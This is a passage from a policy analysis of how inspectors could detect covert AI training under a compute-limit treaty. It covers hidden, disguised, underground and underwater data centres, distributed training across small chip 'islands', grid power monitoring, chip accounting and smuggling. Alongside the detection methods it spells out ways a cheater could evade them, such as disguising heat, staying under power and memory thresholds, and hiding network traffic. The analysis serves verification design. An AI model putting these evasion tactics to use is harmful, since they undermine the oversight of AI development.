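SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) advertises thermal satellite images with a resolution of 3.5 meters that show chillers and substations warming when a site starts up. The company says this often happens days or weeks before any public announcement. It gives examples but no measured detection rate. The main example is a bitcoin mine in Texas, which is also a building full of hot chips, so a thermal image may not distinguish a bitcoin mine from an AI data center.

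Drones can get closer. In December 2025, the analytics company SynMax flew thermal cameras over two data center campuses in Ashburn, Virginia. Its *Vulcan Holiday Update* reports that the company corrected its records where the heat did not match the recorded status. Aircraft and drones can also photograph a building from the side, at a resolution of centimeters. But they need access to the airspace, and a state hiding a data center can refuse it.

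Intercepted communications would probably reveal little about the training run. The chips exchange enormous amounts of data, but they do so over cables inside the facility. Traffic with the outside world, such as downloads of training data, is modest, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that an operator can eliminate it by disconnecting the training network from the internet.

The staff are harder to do without. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, a site with 100,000 H100s would have about 47 a day, or one every half hour. Not all of these need a technician on site, but common repairs are manual, such as reconnecting an optical transceiver (the part that connects a fiber-optic cable to a machine) or cleaning dust from a fiber, so the site would need technicians around the clock. Overhead images would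 show only their parked cars, which FAS considers weak evidence of what goes on inside. The technicians matter more because they might tell someone about the site.

### Finding a site nobody has announced

404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reported in November 2025 that Epoch AI's map of AI data centers covered about 15% of the world's AI compute. By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated its coverage at 46%, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%.

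These percentages are not detection rates, because Epoch AI does not try to map every data center. It concentrates on the largest sites, most of them American and most opened since 2024, and usually starts from a company announcement, a news story or an existing database. Its researchers have also found sites by accident, noticing Amazon and Microsoft data centers in Ohio while looking for one of Meta's buildings nearby. An intelligence service with more money and better satellites would presumably find more, but the owners of these sites made no great effort to hide them.

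*The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that published estimates of China's data center capacity differ by a factor of 15. Its own count is more than 1,000 facilities with a combined capacity of over 24 gigawatts. A secret 200-megawatt site would add less than 1% to that, so nobody could find it by comparing totals.

A verifier could instead have software examine satellite images of a whole country. Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025) is an early attempt. In Clymer's sample, the classifier recognized every data center above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

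Four missed sites are very little evidence about the size below which detection fails. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the true limit could be well below 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten, who report the result, do not say how many larger sites the sample included, which affects how much to trust the perfect score on those sites. If there were twenty, a classifier that normally misses one in ten would still find them all about 12% of the time.

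They also give no rate of false alarms, which would determine whether a national search is practical. If the software wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, a search of a million buildings would produce a thousand false leads. Given time, analysts could narrow these down with targeted satellite observations and thermal images, but the state under suspicion would know that an inspector cannot visit them all.

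### How detection depends on size

Koopmanschap and Barten use Clymer's result, along with data on cooling equipment and ordinary buildings, to judge how hard it is to find facilities of four sizes. They assume about 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent, somewhat less than Teague and colleagues assume.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Visible cooling | If nobody hides it | If the operator hides it |
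|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large | Detectable | Difficult to hide, but possible |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly detectable | Cannot be ruled out |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital or hotel | Much harder to detect | Harder still |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | No distinctive outside sign | Little left to hide |

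A data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents is easier to spot than one with 1,000, mostly because of its cooling equipment. The larger one needs only about 2,000 square meters of floor. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a row of large towers beside such a small building is suspicious. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, operators normally use air-cooled chillers, which supermarkets and offices also use. A facility with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-meter shipping container.

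Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold of 10,000 rests on a single analysis, Clymer's. That analysis is enough to show that detection is possible at that size, but not that smaller sites are undetectable, since intelligence agencies may have unpublished methods. Koopmanschap and Barten are even less sure about deliberate hiding, which they call under-investigated. They can offer only a rough upper bound on the size of the largest possible hidden site, based on the number of chips without a known owner.

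A data center with a given amount of compute will also need less power as chips improve. According to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, that site has about 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW of IT power, or 119 MW per 100,000. Epoch AI expects it to have 904,000 on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028, or 44 MW per 100,000. A verifier who can reliably find only sites above 100 MW would therefore catch a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents if it used Omaha's current mix of chips, but miss it if it used the 2028 mix. If the permanent ceiling is a fixed amount of compute, satellite detection becomes less effective as cheaters gain access to more efficient chips.

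### Disguised and underground sites

The simplest way to hide the facility is to disguise it as another kind of building. Teague and colleagues think an ordinary industrial building would be easiest, since equipment can arrive in normal shipments and nobody wonders why people go to work there. A large building can also make the cooling equipment less conspicuous. Big cooling towers look odd on a small hall, but 43% of American commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower. An operator could put the computers in one corner of a large factory, and the towers on its roof would look normal.

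A 150 MW data center is harder to disguise, because few businesses use that much power day and night. Its operator could pass it off as an aluminum smelter, chip factory, paper mill, chemical plant or bitcoin mine. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 bitcoin mines in the United States, some drawing up to 500 MW.

A disguise of this kind gives observers a false explanation for the heat but doesn't hide it. The verifier could list every site in a country that releases more than 100 MW and ask what each one does. The list would be long but manageable. Pilz and Heim (2023), whose figures Koopmanschap and Barten use, estimated that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW, though they thought this was probably an undercount. If inspectors could visit a sample of the listed sites, a false bitcoin mine would risk discovery. Without access, the verifier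 would have to judge from outside whether a factory's trucks, raw materials and products fit its power use.

An underground site hides the building and, if the operator is careful, much of the construction. The operator could use an old mine, or dig a new cavity and pass the excavation off as mining or civil engineering. Technicians can still reach the machines as easily as in a normal data center.

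Heat is again the difficulty. Iran built its Fordow enrichment plant inside a mountain, but this data center would need some 500 times as much power as an enrichment plant with 10,000 centrifuges. Cooling it with water that warms by 5°C would take about 7 cubic meters every second, the flow of a small river. Cooling towers need less water but must be in the open air. The operator could place the outlets some distance from the cavern, or next to a power station or factory that already releases heat.

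Ground sensors can pick up vibrations from underground fans and compressors, so they are useful where satellite images show nothing. They have to be close to the site, so they can help confirm a suspicion but can't be used to search a whole country. Koopmanschap and Barten add that the operator could dampen the vibrations. Nobody has published a test of any of these methods against a data center that someone was trying to hide underground.

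### Underwater sites

Companies have already put small data centers on the seabed. Microsoft's Project Natick ran 864 servers in a 240-kilowatt steel capsule about 36 meters underwater off Orkney, Scotland, from 2018 to 2020. The Chinese company Highlander has a commercial cluster off Hainan and added a module of about 400 servers to it in 2025. Teague and colleagues asked whether a state could use the same approach to hide 100,000 H100-equivalents.

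Power and cooling would not prevent someone from running a large data center underwater. Undersea cables routinely carry a gigawatt or more, and cold seawater removes heat so well that cooling took only 3% of the total power in Project Natick's first trial. Teague and colleagues assume capsules of 2 MW each, which is larger than any capsule that outsiders have verified operating underwater. At that size, a site of 150 to 200 MW would need 75 to 100 capsules, spread over roughly 2 to 9 hectares of seabed.

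Connecting the racks is harder. The fastest short links between them use copper cables that reach about 3 meters, and the next layer of optical links reaches about 50 meters, so the operator has to pack everything tightly and wire hundreds of network switches. Teague and colleagues consider this expensive but solvable.

Maintenance is the most serious obstacle. Nobody could repair Natick's failed servers until a ship raised the capsule. Fewer than 1% of its servers failed in two years, about an eighth of the rate on land, perhaps because the capsule was full of dry nitrogen and nobody was inside to bump into things. But Natick had no GPUs (chips such as the H100) and did not run anything like a frontier training job, in which thousands of chips must work together and one bad connection can interrupt them all. Nitrogen does little to prevent faults in the optical links. A state could install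 many spare chips and connections and route the work around each failure, but this would take so much money and time that a state would do it only if secrecy mattered more to it than efficiency.

Once the site was running, a satellite would have little chance of seeing it. Light does not penetrate far enough into the water, radar does not penetrate it at all, and currents carry the heat away. Teague and colleagues calculate how fast the current has to be. In their worst case for the operator, the site releases 200 MW into a band of water 100 meters wide and 10 meters deep. Seawater absorbs about 4 million joules per cubic meter for each degree of warming. To keep the warming below 0.3°C, within the sea's natural variation, the water needs to move at

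200,000,000 ÷ (4,000,000 × 0.3 × 100 × 10) ≈ 0.17 meters per second.

Coastal currents are usually faster than this. In a lake or a sheltered inlet the water barely moves, and the surface could warm by 0.7°C, or by more than 2°C in summer, when a layer of warm water sits on top. An operator would therefore avoid calm water, even at sites that might otherwise seem ideal for secret work.

The site's transformers would also hum at 100 or 120 hertz, twice the frequency of the power supply. A floating listening device could detect this from 5 to 20 kilometers away, which is within the 22 kilometers of sea that a coastal state controls. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies, so the verifier would need another tool, such as an underwater drone with sonar, to identify the source. A treaty could give inspectors the right to send a drone or to leave microphones on the seabed.

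The operator is much easier to catch during construction. Only about 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, and the capsules need similar skills and shipyards. About 60 ships can lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of these can lay a power cable large enough for this site. Commercial ships broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can spot one that has switched off its transmitter. After construction, repair ships would have to keep returning to the site, which gives the verifier more chances to detect it.

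Teague and colleagues conclude that a cheat would find a disguised building or a mine much easier than an underwater site. They studied only the underwater case in detail, so this ranking is a judgment, but the maintenance problem alone makes it plausible. The main weakness of watching ships and shipyards is that the verifier may have no suspicious voyage to find if a state laid the cable before the agreement took effect or passed it off as the connection to an offshore wind farm.

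## A training run spread over many small sites

A cheat who cannot hide one large data center could divide the training among many small groups of chips, which researchers call islands, in ordinary buildings, perhaps in different cities. Sixteen H100s fill only two servers, so satellites are of little use for finding an island of that size.

Chips in different cities used to be too poorly connected to train one model together. New training methods have removed much of that obstacle.

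### How separate islands train one model

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior. In an ordinary data center, each chip processes part of a batch of data and calculates a small correction to the parameters. The chips then average their corrections, update the model and start on the next batch. Each step moves roughly as much data between chips as the model contains, so developers put the chips in one building and join them with fast cables.

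The best-known method for distributed training is DiLoCo, which Google researchers introduced in 2023. It works as follows:

1. Every island starts with the same full copy of the model.
2. Each island trains its copy on different data for a set number of steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each island calculates how far its parameters have moved, compresses the result and sends it over the internet.
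4. The software averages these updates, applies the average to the shared starting copy and gives every island the new version. The cycle then repeats.

Suppose the model has 91 billion parameters and each takes up 16 bits. A full update is then about 1.5 trillion bits. Sending it takes about four seconds over a 400-gigabit data center link, but four hours over a 100-megabit internet connection. Compressing the update 150-fold cuts the four hours to less than two minutes. If the sites also exchange updates only once every 19 steps, traffic is 150 × 19 = 2,850 times smaller than if they exchanged uncompressed updates at every step.

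The 150-fold compression is realistic. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) takes this figure from Covenant-72B, a 72.7-billion-parameter model that a group of participants trained over the internet. Their chips spent 94.5% of the time computing, and compression caused almost no loss in the model's quality. The run used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half the lowest proposed ceiling, and is the largest published run of this kind.

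A 2026 version, Decoupled DiLoCo, would suit a cheat even better. It lets different kinds of chips work together, so an actor could add old, unregistered chips. It also keeps training when islands drop out, so inspectors who shut down one island would not stop the run.

### What the separation costs

Rahman built a simulator to estimate how much computing a distributed run wastes. Some is wasted because the copies of the model drift apart as they train separately between exchanges. To account for this, the simulator multiplies the useful compute by 1 − α × log10(H), where H is the number of steps between exchanges and α is about 0.05 for a model with 250 billion parameters. With 50 steps, the run loses about 9%. Compression wastes another 1%.

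Averaging many copies usually wastes far more compute. Each copy has trained on different data and may have reached a different solution, and the average of two good solutions can be worse than either. In the simulated runs, averaging alone leaves between 15% and 90% of the compute useful.

Memory is another problem, because every island must hold the whole model. For a given amount of compute, there is an efficient balance between model size and the amount of training data. If an island has little memory, the developer has to train too small a model on too much data, which researchers call overtraining.

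In one simulated run, 34 islands perform about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. After the losses from distribution, this is equivalent to 10^25 FLOP in a single data center. The model is also overtrained, so an efficient developer could match its quality with 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The table lists the cheapest setups that the simulator found for islands of at most 16 H100-equivalents with 100-megabit connections, running for about two years.

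| Compute after distribution losses | Islands | Hardware cost | Efficient run of equal quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP (as for Llama 3.1 405B) | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

Going from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP multiplies the hardware cost by more than 120, but the result is only about three times as good by the measure in the last column. (This measure somewhat understates the value of these runs, because developers often overtrain on purpose to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run.) Small islands are therefore a much greater threat to a low ceiling than to a high one.

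The bottom rows are also the least certain. Rahman fitted the main penalties to experiments with no more than 16 billion parameters and 16 copies, then extrapolated to up to 250 times as many copies. The simulator also assumes the cheat never runs out of fresh training data. The top row depends much less on such guesses, since two islands are well within what researchers have already tried.

### The sixteen-chip limit

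The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the strictest test case. It lets an owner keep at most 16 H100s together unregistered. Even on optimistic assumptions, those chips would take two years to reach the treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, which the drafters thought would be somewhat impractical for a cheat. They also wanted a chip limit that hobbyists would not exceed by accident, and considered lowering it to 8 if necessary.

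The treaty already bans distributed training. It counts chips in different places as one cluster if they work on the same job or are connected by links faster than 25 gigabits per second. But DiLoCo needs far less bandwidth than that, so a run using it could stay under the link-speed threshold. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges that an inspector who found a single site might also be unable to prove that it was part of anything larger.

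Another weakness of the original limit was that it counted only computing speed. Fifty of Nvidia's older A100 chips are slightly slower than sixteen H100s, so their owner would not have had to register them. But they have 4,000 gigabytes of fast memory, compared with 1,280 for the H100s, so they can hold a much larger model. MIRI has since changed the definition so that owners must also register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory.

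According to Rahman, the change cuts the largest model that an unregistered island can hold from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. A cheater would need about five times as many islands to produce a model of the same quality, and a 10^25 FLOP run would cost about 50% more. In an earlier summary of the research, MIRI wrote that the cost would nearly double for frontier-scale models.

At the treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, however, the memory limit changes nothing. The cheapest setup in the simulation already used two islands of sixteen H100s, and each island had exactly 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Halving the permitted size would raise the number of islands only to about four.

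*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, suggests that internet providers could look for suspicious data transfers, but warns that a competent adversary might evade detection. Rahman is more pessimistic, because a site can take part in a run of more than 10^25 FLOP with under 40 megabits per second of traffic, less than an average American household's connection can carry. The traffic is encrypted, and the operator can vary its timing and route it through other servers without slowing the chips. Few governments would cap all their citizens' connections at 10 megabits per second, though doing so would raise the cost of a 10^25 FLOP run from $31 million to $2.8 billion.

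*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training keeps improving, large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade. But each site would still need electricity, and nearly every place that could host one already has an electricity meter.

### An island on its own meter

Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, asks whether monitoring the US power grid could reveal islands as small as sixteen chips. An H100 uses about 1 kilowatt during training, including its share of the server's processors and fans. Sixteen use about 16 kilowatts, and cooling adds roughly 60%, for a total of about 26 kilowatts, compared with 1.2 kilowatts for an average American household.

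That rules out ordinary houses. An island would use at least half the capacity of the transformer that typically supplies a group of homes, and would probably need a second air conditioner running all year. Utilities already look for much smaller loads. Sacramento's utility gave police the addresses of customers who averaged more than about 3.8 kilowatts, because those customers might be growing cannabis.

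An island is easier to hide behind a business meter, because about 943,000 American commercial buildings average more than 25 kilowatts. Its load factor, which is average power divided by peak power, still gives it away. An office that averages 30 kilowatts and peaks at 60 has a load factor of 0.5, which is typical of a business that closes at night. An island trains around the clock, so its load factor is close to 1. About 85% of American commercial meters already record consumption every hour or every 15 minutes, which is often enough to calculate the load factor.

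Parshall checked 796 buildings that drew an average of at least 50 kilowatts, and only six had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. If the same share held for the roughly 490,000 American buildings of that size, inspectors would have about 3,700 to look into. But most of the sample were university and public buildings. The study also gives no load factors for buildings as small as a 26-kilowatt island, so the number of false leads there could be quite different.

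The operator could imitate a shop by training only half the time. The run would then need twice as many islands or take twice as long.

### Stolen power in British Columbia

An operator could also steal electricity by connecting the island ahead of the meter. Utilities look for theft by energy balancing. They calculate how much power is not being paid for by measuring the power entering part of the grid, then subtracting what customers' meters record and the usual losses in wires and transformers.

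Parshall tried this with data from the California Institute of Technology's campus network. After subtraction, the remaining signal typically varied by about 4 or 5 kilowatts, so a 26-kilowatt island switching on stood out clearly. But it was only slightly larger than the day's biggest ordinary jump, 19 to 24 kilowatts. An island that was already running when the measurements began would look like part of the normal losses until it stopped or restarted. Nobody has published a similar test on a utility's own lines, where meters take readings less often and have less exact clocks.

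The best precedent is from British Columbia, where cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s. Police records suggest that the lamps at each site used 20 to 32 kilowatts, about as much as a sixteen-chip island. Parshall estimates from these figures that there were 3,000 to 4,800 sites, or as few as 1,200 if ventilation and cooling also used a lot of power. The utility, BC Hydro, recorded only about 430 to 590 thefts a year in 2006–2010.

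BC Hydro installed smart meters and eventually compared their readings with measurements from about 9,100 points on the grid. These points covered some 1,500 feeders, the lines that carry power from local substations to customers, with about 1,300 customer meters on each. Software ranked the discrepancies, and field crews looked for the cause. The utility reported that theft fell by more than 80%.

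Energy balancing on the feeders explains little of the drop in theft, because theft had been falling since 2012 and BC Hydro began using the method on them only in 2015. The earlier gains came from the smart meters and from analysis of individual meters and transformers. The case does show that a utility can find thousands of hidden loads of this size, but the growers were stealing their electricity. If an island's operator pays for the electricity, its consumption appears on both sides of the balance and cancels out.

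### An island behind a larger customer's meter

An island is hardest to detect inside a factory, hospital or office complex that pays one electricity bill for the whole site. Energy balancing shows no missing power, and the host's daily changes in power use hide the island's steady load. Parshall assumes that an island goes unnoticed if it uses less than a fifth of the host's average power. Under that assumption, a sixteen-chip island needs a host that averages at least 128 kilowatts, and the United States has about 235,000 such hosts.

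Very fast meters might still pick up the rhythm of training. In one recorded job, power use rose and fell about every ten seconds as the chips alternated between heavy and light work. When Parshall added this signal to real grid recordings, a detector nearly always found it if the island drew its power from one of the supply's three wires, but usually missed it if the island spread its load evenly over all three. False alarms are an even larger obstacle, since one a day on each of America's 200,000 feeders would mean six million a month.

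That leaves random inspections. Suppose a run uses S islands, each with a different host, among N possible hosts. Inspectors visit k hosts at random and never return to the same one. Each island then has a k/N chance of receiving a visit, and the chance that the inspectors miss every island is about

(1 − k/N)^S.

For a 95% chance of finding at least one, this must equal 0.05, which gives

k = N × (1 − 0.05^(1/S)).

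Parshall calculates that a 10^26 FLOP run lasting two years needs 131 islands if their memory is unlimited. Since 0.05^(1/131) is about 0.977, inspectors have to visit 2.3% of the 235,000 hosts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one island. That is about 5,300 visits over the two years, or 2,650 a year. For comparison, the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, makes about 30,000 inspections a year. If the inspectors work at a steady rate, they have an even chance of finding an island within the first six months.

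A cheater would gain little by hurrying. Finishing in six months would take about four times as many islands, and inspectors would need almost the same number of visits per year to find one of them.

The table gives results for sixteen-chip islands with 1-gigabit connections, with and without the treaty's memory limit.

| Training run | Islands, unlimited memory | Inspections a year | Islands, 1,280 GB each | Inspections a year |
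|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 13 | 24,112 | 15 | 21,209 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 131 | 2,649 | 298 | 1,172 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 1,313 | 267 | 33,838 | 10 |

Larger runs are easier to catch because they need more islands, and inspectors have to find only one. The study does not calculate the case of 10^24 FLOP, but its formula applies there too. A run of that size would need only two islands, so inspectors would have to visit 78% of all possible hosts, or about 91,000 a year. Random inspection is therefore least practical at the ceiling that MIRI proposes.

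These island counts are far below Rahman's estimate of 4,706 for a 10^26 FLOP run. Parshall uses a modified version of the same simulator, with connections ten times as fast and a milder penalty for averaging many copies. If Rahman's count is closer to the truth, the inspectors' work is easier still, and about 75 visits a year would be enough.

Other assumptions behind the table favor the inspectors. One is that the inspectors know the size of the islands and can therefore choose the right pool of hosts. If they don't, the number of visits needed for unlimited-memory islands rises to about 40,000 a year for a 10^25 FLOP run and 6,700 for a 10^26 FLOP run. Another is that every visit to the right building succeeds, although an operator might disguise the racks as ordinary servers or switch them off in time. If half of these visits fail, the inspectors need twice as many.

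The one-fifth rule is also optimistic because it assumes that the utility notices every island above that share. Parshall tested a simple method that flags any customer whose monthly consumption rises by at least 20% and stays up for six months. It missed 17% to 26% of such islands. Adding the missed hosts back to the pool roughly doubles the number of inspections. If visits also fail half the time, the total reaches about 10,000 a year for a 10^26 FLOP run and more than 90,000 for a 10^25 FLOP run, even when the inspectors know the island size.

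Larger islands would not necessarily help the cheater. An island of 2,048 chips draws 3.3 megawatts, and fewer than a thousand American sites could hide it. One such island is enough for a 10^26 FLOP run, but 329 inspections a year would give a 95% chance of finding the island.

Whether a 95% detection rate is enough to deter cheating depends on the gain and the penalty. In Parshall's simple model, an actor cheats if the chance of success times the gain exceeds the chance of being caught times the penalty. A 95% rate therefore deters an actor only if the gain is less than 19 times the penalty.

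Every island needs a host, an electrician, an internet connection and about one repair visit a year, so many more people would come into contact with a secret run on 131 islands than with one at a single site of the same capacity. Rahman expects rewards for whistleblowers to work well against companies but poorly against states. Investigators who find one island could also trace the others through purchase records or network equipment. Because training with the newer methods can continue after an island is lost, Rahman advises inspectors to visit all the suspected sites at once.

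### What the grid study leaves out

Parshall does not consider power from outside the grid. An operator with solar panels and batteries, or with a generator, would not appear in any utility's records. The equipment might be visible from above, but nobody has estimated how many islands could run this way or how reliably satellites would find them.

The study also doesn't address whether a verifier could legally collect the data. Detailed meter readings reveal a lot about what happens inside a building, and Sacramento's practice of passing customers' addresses to the police led to a lawsuit. American law protects businesses less than homes, and officials can sometimes inspect commercial premises with an administrative warrant, which is easier to obtain than a criminal one. Other countries have different rules.

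More efficient chips will make islands harder to find, just as they make large data centers harder to find. With Nvidia's newer B200 chips, an island with the capacity of sixteen H100s needs only about 18 kilowatts, so smaller businesses could hide it.

All the calculations assume nobody has falsified the meter readings. This is reasonable when a government is searching its own territory for a private company's covert project, the case Parshall studied. A government running the covert project itself could alter the utility's records and put the islands in its own ministries, military bases and state-owned factories. Foreign inspectors would then need their own instruments on the grid and the right to enter those buildings.

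## AI chips missing from the count

A factory's electricity use can conceal a cluster of sixteen AI chips, but one company makes nearly all such chips. A verifier could record each chip as it leaves the company's factories and follow it to a monitored building, instead of searching the world for buildings that might contain chips. Scher and Thiergart would do both but expect chip tracking to be more reliable. Distributed training can be spread across several buildings, none of which has to look suspicious. Chips are also closer to what the agreement restricts, since many data centers don't train AI at all, as MIRI's *Summary* of their work points out.

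To track chips, the verifier first locates every existing one through declarations and inspections, then uses cameras or repeat visits to confirm that they stay where they are. Chips might eventually report their own locations too. New chips enter the register at the factory. If factory registration worked perfectly, Koopmanschap and Barten note, the verifier would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement took effect.

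### From the lithography machine to the data center

Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines used to produce AI chips. These machines print features smaller than a virus onto silicon, and one at an Intel plant weighs 165 tons. The Taiwanese company TSMC uses EUV machines to make processors for Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, which design chips but don't manufacture them.

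A processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of very fast memory that sit beside it. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* describes this memory as the most expensive component of an AI chip. Three companies make most of it and ship it to TSMC, which joins it with the processor in a single package. Other companies build the finished chips into servers.

| Step | Main firms | What an inspector could count |
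|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML | Machines delivered, and where each one is |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Silicon wafers used, good processors, rejects |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Memory stacks made and shipped |
| Packaging | TSMC | Processors and stacks going in, finished chips coming out |
| Server assembly | Supermicro, Dell, Asus and others | Chips received, servers shipped |
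| Installation | Cloud companies and other buyers | Serial numbers in the racks |

An inspector can check these counts against each other. Suppose each chip needs eight memory stacks, and the memory makers ship 8.4 million stacks to a plant that reports one million finished chips. The other 400,000 stacks may be in a storeroom, in chips that failed testing, or in 50,000 chips that nobody reported, so the inspector has to count the rejects as carefully as the finished chips.

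Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes an attempt to estimate from outside how much processor, memory and packaging capacity the leading designers use. The researchers assign components to the quarter when a factory used them rather than when the chip was sold, because otherwise ordinary delays would look like missing parts.

Inspectors at TSMC would not see every AI chip. Huawei's chips, about 6% of the total in 2025, come from a separate supply chain because US export controls restrict the company's access to TSMC. Counting also gets harder after packaging, when chips go from a few factories to many buyers.

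### Produced, destroyed, located

The basic calculation is the one nuclear inspectors use for plutonium:

chips unaccounted for = chips produced − chips destroyed − chips located.

In the Epoch AI data that Koopmanschap and Barten used, 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips have a named owner. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese customers whom Epoch AI does not list separately, and 3.36 million to "other" owners.

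Koopmanschap and Barten call these units chips, but they are almost certainly H100-equivalents. In Epoch AI's production data, three Nvidia models for the Chinese market (the A800, H800 and H20) add up to about 1.2 million physical chips by the end of 2024. That exceeds the 1.12 million in the Chinese category, which also includes Huawei's chips.

Most of the 4.5 million are probably not hidden. Epoch AI explains that the "other" owners include smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, national AI projects, research laboratories and businesses that buy their own chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for. It also helps that ownership is concentrated. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), five American companies own more than 70% of the world's AI compute, and Google alone has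 about 5 million H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI's data show who owns the chips but not which country they are in, so an inspector could not yet count all 15.7 million as located.

Many chips have also been sold but are not yet running at any given time. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. The other 4 to 8 million were in warehouses, server factories or unfinished data centers. If someone diverts a chip at this stage, it looks delayed, so others may not realize for months that it is missing.

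A small error in this calculation can hide a very large project. One percent of 20.2 million H100-equivalents is about 200,000, as many as Epoch AI lists for the world's largest AI data center in February 2025. That much hardware could perform 10^27 FLOP in about two months and 10^24 FLOP in under an hour and a half.

The public figures have margins of error much larger than 1%. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* bases its estimates mainly on revenue, prices and media reports, and most of its 90% confidence intervals span about a factor of two. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "other" category, which had inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%. An inspector with access to TSMC's and Nvidia's records would know production far more precisely.

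The number of chips destroyed would still be uncertain. Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips, which makes little difference for its purposes because most of the stock is new. A verifier can't ignore retirements, because an actor could keep 200,000 chips off the register by reporting that they wore out. Inspectors would have to watch the chips being destroyed or examine the remains.

Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that total compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. Applying that growth to the roughly 12 million H100-equivalents sold by mid-2025 gives about 31 million by mid-2026, when a 1% error in the count would be about 310,000 H100-equivalents.

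### Smuggling to China

US export controls are a real-world test of how easily chips go missing. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had nevertheless moved 660,000 H100-equivalents there by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI compute and a third of China's.

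Epoch AI's researchers estimated this number in two ways. First, they added up the chips reported in indictments and news investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. Second, they multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one might handle, and got 700,000. An earlier estimate by an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk was 452,000, well within Epoch AI's range.

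The two methods' agreement is reassuring, but neither measures how often smugglers get caught. The first assumes that investigators and journalists have found roughly a quarter of the diverted chips, with a plausible range of 10% to 80%. That assumption is based on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but nobody knows the true rate for chips.

Two cases make up about 90% of the known volume. In one, the US Justice Department indicted several people connected with the server maker Supermicro, including an executive, over $2.5 billion worth of servers. It alleges that they sold the servers to a front company, which then sent most of them on to China. In the other, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 when it catalogued the company's sites. The formula above gives a gap of about 50,000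 chips for Megaspeed, but the count alone can't prove that they went to China.

### How the cases came to light

Checking whether the buyer could use the servers it bought would have exposed the Supermicro scheme. According to the indictment, the front company had nowhere to store or run so many. An inspector could compare every large buyer's purchases with its floor space and power supply without access to the chips.

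Customs records provide another check because the importing and exporting countries each record the same trade. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that in 2024–25 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The difference is consistent with large-scale smuggling, though it doesn't identify the smugglers. Fortune (2025) reported that the United States had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, and that Malaysia had set up a task force to tighten its rules.

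Searches for individual chips in public records find much less. In six months of Chinese procurement records, C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found that universities and research institutions had bought 56 restricted Nvidia chips worth $1.7 million. In trade data for 2023 to 2025, it found 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million. Together these are worth less than 1% of the value of the Supermicro case. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the problem, since it counted only chips that the documents named.

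Journalists learned a lot by talking to the sellers. In 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors online and spoke to 25 of them, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes how private messages exposed smuggling to Russia as well as China.

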